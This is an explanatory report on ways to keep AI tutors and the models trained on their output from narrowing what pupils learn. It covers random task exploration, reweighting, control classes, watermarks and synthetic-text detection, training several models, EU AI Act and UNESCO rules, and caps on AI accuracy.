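Most safeguards for AI teaching try to give the feedback loop an independent check, like the result of a game of Go. They do this by gathering evidence that the tutor didn't choose or by keeping text that no model has influenced. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards on film recommenders, simulated users and very small language models. No known test has followed pupils through repeated retraining.

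### Tasks chosen by chance

If a tutor explores by choosing 5% of tasks at random instead of by forecast, a pupil who does 200 tasks gets about 10 random ones. At three minutes each, these take about half an hour out of ten hours of practice.

Ten answers give little information about one pupil, but pooled across pupils they give more about the tasks. If 1,000 pupils each answer ten tasks assigned at random from a bank of 200, each task collects about 50 answers, enough to estimate its success rate to within about 14 percentage points.

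But exploration hardly changes what the pupil practises. Suppose the algebra tutor has drifted to setting computations nine times in ten, while half the questions in its bank ask for explanations. With 5% exploration, the share of explanations rises only from 10% to 12%. The developer may learn that the tutor is neglecting something pupils can do, but someone still has to change the tutor.

Exploring only with tasks that suit the pupil, as Pelánek and colleagues suggested, disrupts learning less. But if the tutor's own rules decide which tasks are suitable, exploration can't show that a prerequisite in those rules is mistaken.

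Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe a recommender at one extreme that picks everything at random. It has no feedback loop, but it also learns nothing from its users, and its recommendations become unacceptably bad. They illustrate the opposite extreme with two viewers who both like drama, one of whom also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the recommender happens to show both a drama, it gets two high ratings, shows them more drama, and infers that they have the same taste, when showing both a single science-fiction film would have revealed the difference.

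### Correcting for which tasks pupils saw

A developer can also correct the log afterwards by giving more weight to answers from pupils who were unlikely to get a task. Suppose 100 pupils calculate fluently and 100 slowly. The tutor gives the problem about Jana's mistake to 80 fluent pupils and 20 slow ones, and 72 of the fluent pupils and 8 of the slow ones solve it. The success rate in the log is 80%. If all 200 pupils had tried the problem and each group had succeeded at the same rate (90% for fluent pupils and 40% for slow ones), the overall rate would have been 65%.

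A fluent pupil had a 0.8 chance of being given the problem, so each fluent pupil's answer counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. Each slow pupil's answer counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted successes are 90 + 40 = 130 out of 200 pupils, or 65%.

The corrected figure is less certain, since one lucky guess by a slow pupil now moves it by 2.5 points. If the tutor had never given the problem to slow pupils, there would be no answers to weight. The correction therefore works best alongside exploration, which gives every pupil some chance of being assigned each task. It also requires the tutor to log those chances.

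Krauth and colleagues calculate their weights from the recommender's own predictions, so a company only has to change how much each record counts in training. In several simulated settings, their method predicted users' ratings better than earlier corrections, and it could reduce similarity between recommendations where the feedback loop had caused it. However, their model treats each user's true taste as fixed, whereas a pupil's ability depends on the tasks the pupil has done. The correction can estimate how slow pupils would have answered tasks they weren't given, but it can't replace the practice they missed.

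Most of the evidence on such corrections comes from outside education. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for fixes tested over several rounds of retraining or on live users, and 24 qualified. All but two were about recommenders, and none was about education, though the reviewers searched only computing sources and could have missed trials in education journals. Thirteen of the 24 measured only performance, such as how often users clicked. The review also cites simulations in which fixes that worked at first failed later, so a short trial of a corrected tutor could be misleading.

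### Targets for breadth

A school can set a minimum share for each kind of task. If explanations must make up at least 30% of the algebra problems, the drift toward computation stops at 70%, and the effective number of types is about 1.8 instead of 1.4. The Taipei trial set similar minimums for difficulty, and the adaptive tutor still helped beginners, so minimums can coexist with personalisation. But both groups had the same minimums, so the trial can't measure their effect.

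Targets depend on labels, which AI tools often get wrong, so a company could meet a target by making only superficial changes to computations. Similarly, prompts for diversity mostly changed the wording.

Someone also has to decide which kinds of task to count. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that any list of knowledge worth protecting reflects a judgement about whose expertise matters. They suggest classifying knowledge by level: facts, procedures, understanding of causes, and the ability to judge and direct one's own learning. They expect AI to replace recall and routine procedure most readily, and judgement least. A school could set targets by these levels, but methods nobody thought to list would still be unprotected.

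### Classes without the tutor

A school system can randomly choose some classes to go without the AI tutor. Their results would show what pupils learn without it, which Wisconsin didn't know about its extra help. Their essays would also provide recent writing by people the tutor had not taught, which developers will need if pupils' writing increasingly reflects AI teaching.

A study of narrowing needs many classes because variety is measured across a group, so ten classes of 30 pupils provide ten measurements, not 300. Classes with the tutor must also stay separate from those without it. If pupils without the tutor use a chatbot at home or copy friends who have it, the groups will become more alike, and a researcher could miss a harmful influence because it reached everyone.

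The main objection to comparison classes is that their pupils may lose out, as they did in Taipei. In Maryland the comparison students did better, but nobody could have known that beforehand. A district can reduce the unfairness by introducing the tutor in stages, with schools in random order, so that schools still waiting serve as the comparison. But the comparison ends when the last school gets the tutor, so it would miss narrowing that takes years to appear.

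### Working alone first

Requiring pupils to attempt a task before they get AI help makes them find their own approach and gives the school a record of what they can do unaided. In the theory of knowledge collapse, this requirement would also set a minimum level of effort. The evidence for the requirement is indirect. The Turkish and Taipei trials both included chatbots that held back answers, but neither trial compared how varied pupils' work was when they worked alone first and when they consulted AI first.

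Requiring pupils to write a first draft unaided is probably not enough. In experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues and by Inoshita and colleagues, models that revised students' own essays changed them in similar ways, so the rule also has to limit what the AI may do next. The pupil still has to fix a weak argument if the AI only comments on it, but an AI rewrite can replace the argument. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a pupil at home can type a token attempt to unlock the answer.

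### Dated text and marks on synthetic text

The simplest safeguard in the training link is to keep human text from before ChatGPT's release and add new data to it instead of replacing it. The old text is also a baseline for tools that try to filter newer text.

Newer text would be easier to sort if synthetic text carried a mark. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires companies whose systems generate text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. One kind of mark is a small bias in word choice. Before choosing each word, the program uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half, and it favours one half. In 200 words of human text, about 100 come from the favoured half, give or take 7. If the model chooses from that half 70% of the time, the count is about 140, which would almost never happen by chance.

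In a 20-word homework answer, the expected number of words that the mark favours is 10 if a pupil wrote it and 14 if a chatbot did, give or take 2, so one answer is not enough to tell them apart. A line of algebra leaves almost no choice of words, so it can hardly carry a mark. Paraphrasing can remove the mark from a longer text, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can switch marking off. The Act also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, which could cover a chatbot that tidies a pupil's essay. Even a perfect mark would not detect what pupils write in their own words after learning from a chatbot.

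### Detecting synthetic text before training

When text carries no mark showing that it is machine-written, a developer has to judge the text itself. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whole batches of documents. The test measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Models tend to agree more about machine-written text than about human writing. The test compares these measurements with those from a clean sample, known to predate generative AI. It expresses the difference as a single distance, scaled by how much clean text normally varies, and flags a batch if clean text would rarely be that far from the sample.

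The first results are from small tests. The score ranked 36 artificial collections almost perfectly by how much synthetic text they contained (a rank correlation of 0.93). But the synthetic text consisted of repetitive, hand-written templates, and vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. Another test excluded from the panel any model related to the one that had generated the text. A randomly chosen generated document then scored as more suspicious than a clean one between 82% and 96% of the time, but each comparison had only 12 documents of each kind.

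False alarms matter for school writing because some honest text is repetitive. With a simple threshold that should have flagged 5% of clean documents, the program flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic ones. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of clean text brought the false alarm rate to between 4% and 7% for all six kinds of text. The researchers had generated five of the six kinds, including the legal and clinical documents, from templates. Thirty answers to the same homework question would also repeat one another, so a developer would need a comparison sample of real pupils' work from before 2022.

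The score can also contribute to narrowing. Because the distance grows when a batch departs from typical text in any direction, the score can flag unusually rich writing as well as machine-written text. If a developer then deletes the text that looks least typical, the filter removes variety.

Myakala and colleagues also tested whether deleting suspicious batches helps a model learn. They mixed eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% synthetic and trained a small model on what remained after each round of deletion. The model had learned nearly all the facts before any deletion, which left little room for improvement. Deleting 75% of the batches removed some of the facts, and the model's recall fell from 100% to 75% in one test and from 88% to 63% in the other. They have not yet tested text from several generations of retraining or compared their score with existing detectors.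 Their method took thousands of processor-hours per billion tokens, though an optimised set-up would probably take fewer.

A developer could select the useful part of synthetic text instead of removing all of it. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a program to choose synthetic examples that pull each new model back towards a set of examples labelled as good. If the average explanation should have 40 words and the model has drifted to 46, the filter would keep more of the shorter ones. Han and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks even when each generation adds no more data than the last, provided the filter always pulls strongly enough. Their experiments used simple statistical distributions, not language. The result can be only as good as the labelled examples, so the filter does not protect a method missing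 from them.

### More models, each with less data

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tests whether several models degrade less than one when the total amount of training data stays the same. Hodel and West divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share, then wrote continuations of those passages. The researchers pooled the continuations, divided them equally among the copies, and trained again. They repeated this for ten rounds, with two families of models, and scored the models by perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

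The single model was best only for the first two or three rounds, after which its perplexity rose quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four models did best. Hodel and West's explanation is that a model trained on its own output learns little and repeats its own mistakes, but a model trained on pooled text may learn something it lacks from another model's output. With a model almost three times as large, the single copy deteriorated faster, and groups of 16 copies did best over ten rounds.

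A model learns less when it is trained on less data. With 16 models, each trained on only about 50,000 tokens, the group began with the worst scores, though it improved in later rounds. If one article in the collection describes an unusual method of long division, only one of the 16 models is trained on it in the first round. The others can learn the method only if that model reproduces it in text they are later trained on. Schools would have to accept weaker tutors at first in return for better ones several generations later, so today's pupils would be worse off.

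How much of this applies to real companies depends on how closely their conditions match the experiment's. The models trained mostly on data that was replaced each round, which makes collapse more likely. When 10% of each round's data was human text, the single model benefited most and the gap between groups shrank, though the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds. Perplexity on Wikipedia also measures accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that the groups produced more varied text.

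The models differed only because they happened to receive different articles. Commercial models differ in design and data but share tendencies such as favouring computation, so having more of them might slow model collapse without giving pupils a wider range of tasks. Hodel and West propose that governments monitor how similar models are and subsidise specialised ones that use less common data or serve minority communities. A tutor built around a particular curriculum would fit that proposal better than another general chatbot.

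### What the EU and UNESCO ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers part of the loop. Annex III classifies AI used to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results are used to steer a person's learning at a school, college or training institution. An adaptive tutor that chooses tasks based on its assessment of a pupil would normally qualify.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose high-risk systems continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, which it describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Companies must also take measures against any loops that arise. The article does not prescribe a method, but possible measures could include sometimes assigning tasks the system would not otherwise choose, or correcting the data for which tasks pupils saw.

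These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, which include educational ones, from 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. They will apply to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). Regulators therefore have no record yet of how well the rule works for tutors.

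The Act's wording leaves several gaps. It refers to biased outputs, but it is unclear whether a tutor is biased if it moves every pupil equally towards computation, or whether a system "continues to learn" if the company retrains it once a year and releases a new version, as Wisconsin did with its dropout scores. Deman (2026) groups feedback loops with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, as problems that arise during use, so tests before release may miss them. A general chatbot that pupils use for homework may not count as high-risk, because the classification depends on its maker's intended use.

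In UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education, Wayne Holmes and Fengchun Miao warned that models would train on web text written by earlier models, and that AI could reduce the diversity of opinions and further marginalise minority voices. UNESCO asks governments to promote plural opinions and ways of expressing ideas, to test tools locally, and to set a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in classrooms. The guidance addresses the narrowing of ideas more directly than the AI Act does, but it is not binding, and it gives ministries no way to measure whether pupils' ideas are becoming more alike.

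### Slower updating

The case for retraining AI systems slowly rests on a theorem by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, whose proof assumes strong segregation between groups. If one school is twice the size of the other, the range of segregation must include cases where pupils are more than 40 times as likely to talk to a given schoolmate as to a given pupil elsewhere. They say this assumption simplifies the proof and is not strictly necessary, but the theorem does not show that fast updating makes learning worse in every real network.

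Slow updating also delays useful information, such as corrections to wrong explanations, which a tutor should make the same day. The danger in the theoretical model comes from training on beliefs that the AI has already shaped, so a company could correct facts quickly and retrain slowly on what users write. That would keep most of the benefit, but someone would have to distinguish discoveries from opinions the AI has spread. Using separate systems for separate subjects would also limit the feedback, though this idea has been tested only in a simple theoretical case.

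### A cap on accuracy

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar propose a more drastic limit, in which a regulator deliberately makes AI advice less precise so that people keep learning. They model this as adding random noise to the advice. Precision is the inverse of error variance, so if the advice has an error variance of 0.25, adding noise with the same variance cuts its precision from 4 to 2. The regulator first blocks the advice completely for a period so that people rebuild shared knowledge by their own effort, then allows it up to a permanent cap on precision.

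MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, describes both phases, the ban and the cap, as generally necessary. But in the paper's model, the ban is unnecessary if people still know enough when the policy starts, and the cap is unnecessary if AI is below the best accuracy. If shared knowledge has already fallen below a critical level, even a complete ban will not restore it.

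The proof also leaves out what people lose during the ban. It measures a policy by average welfare over an endless future, so any finite period counts for nothing. By that measure, a one-year ban and a fifty-year ban are equally good if both lead to the same cap. The people who go without help during the ban may be the ones who need it most, since beginners made almost all of the gains in Taipei, and Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of customer-support staff in which less experienced workers gained most from AI.

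Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that a cap on AI accuracy could work. A company that alone made its product worse would lose customers to its rivals. Accuracy has many dimensions, so a regulator would struggle to define it, and governments could not easily check compliance abroad. The theory leaves open how sharply people cut their effort, so they propose measuring this by comparing workplaces or regions that adopt AI at different times. They warn that such a study would capture short-term responses better than the long-term ones that matter in the theory.

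They do expect rules for particular sectors to be more practical, and schools are a plausible case. A school can limit help without limiting accuracy by using a tutor that gives correct hints but withholds the final answer. Adding noise would be worse for pupils. The model assumes that people know how reliable advice is and weigh it accordingly, but a thirteen-year-old who gets a wrong answer may learn it. The Turkish trial also gives some support for hints, although in the puzzle experiment by Kumar and colleagues, guidance left people worse at working alone.

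Kallel and El Louadi prefer to strengthen the ways people share what they learn, which was always beneficial in the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. This may be needed, since work that Kallel and El Louadi cite found that questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. People may have moved the same reasoning to private chats, where others can't learn from it.

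However, sharing has diminishing returns in the model. The AI accuracy at which a community's knowledge collapses rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool what they learn. If the elasticity of effort is 5, raising that threshold by one unit of precision requires a pool about 12 times as large. A public archive of pupils' and teachers' worked explanations would therefore help a small, isolated school system much more than one that already shares its materials widely.
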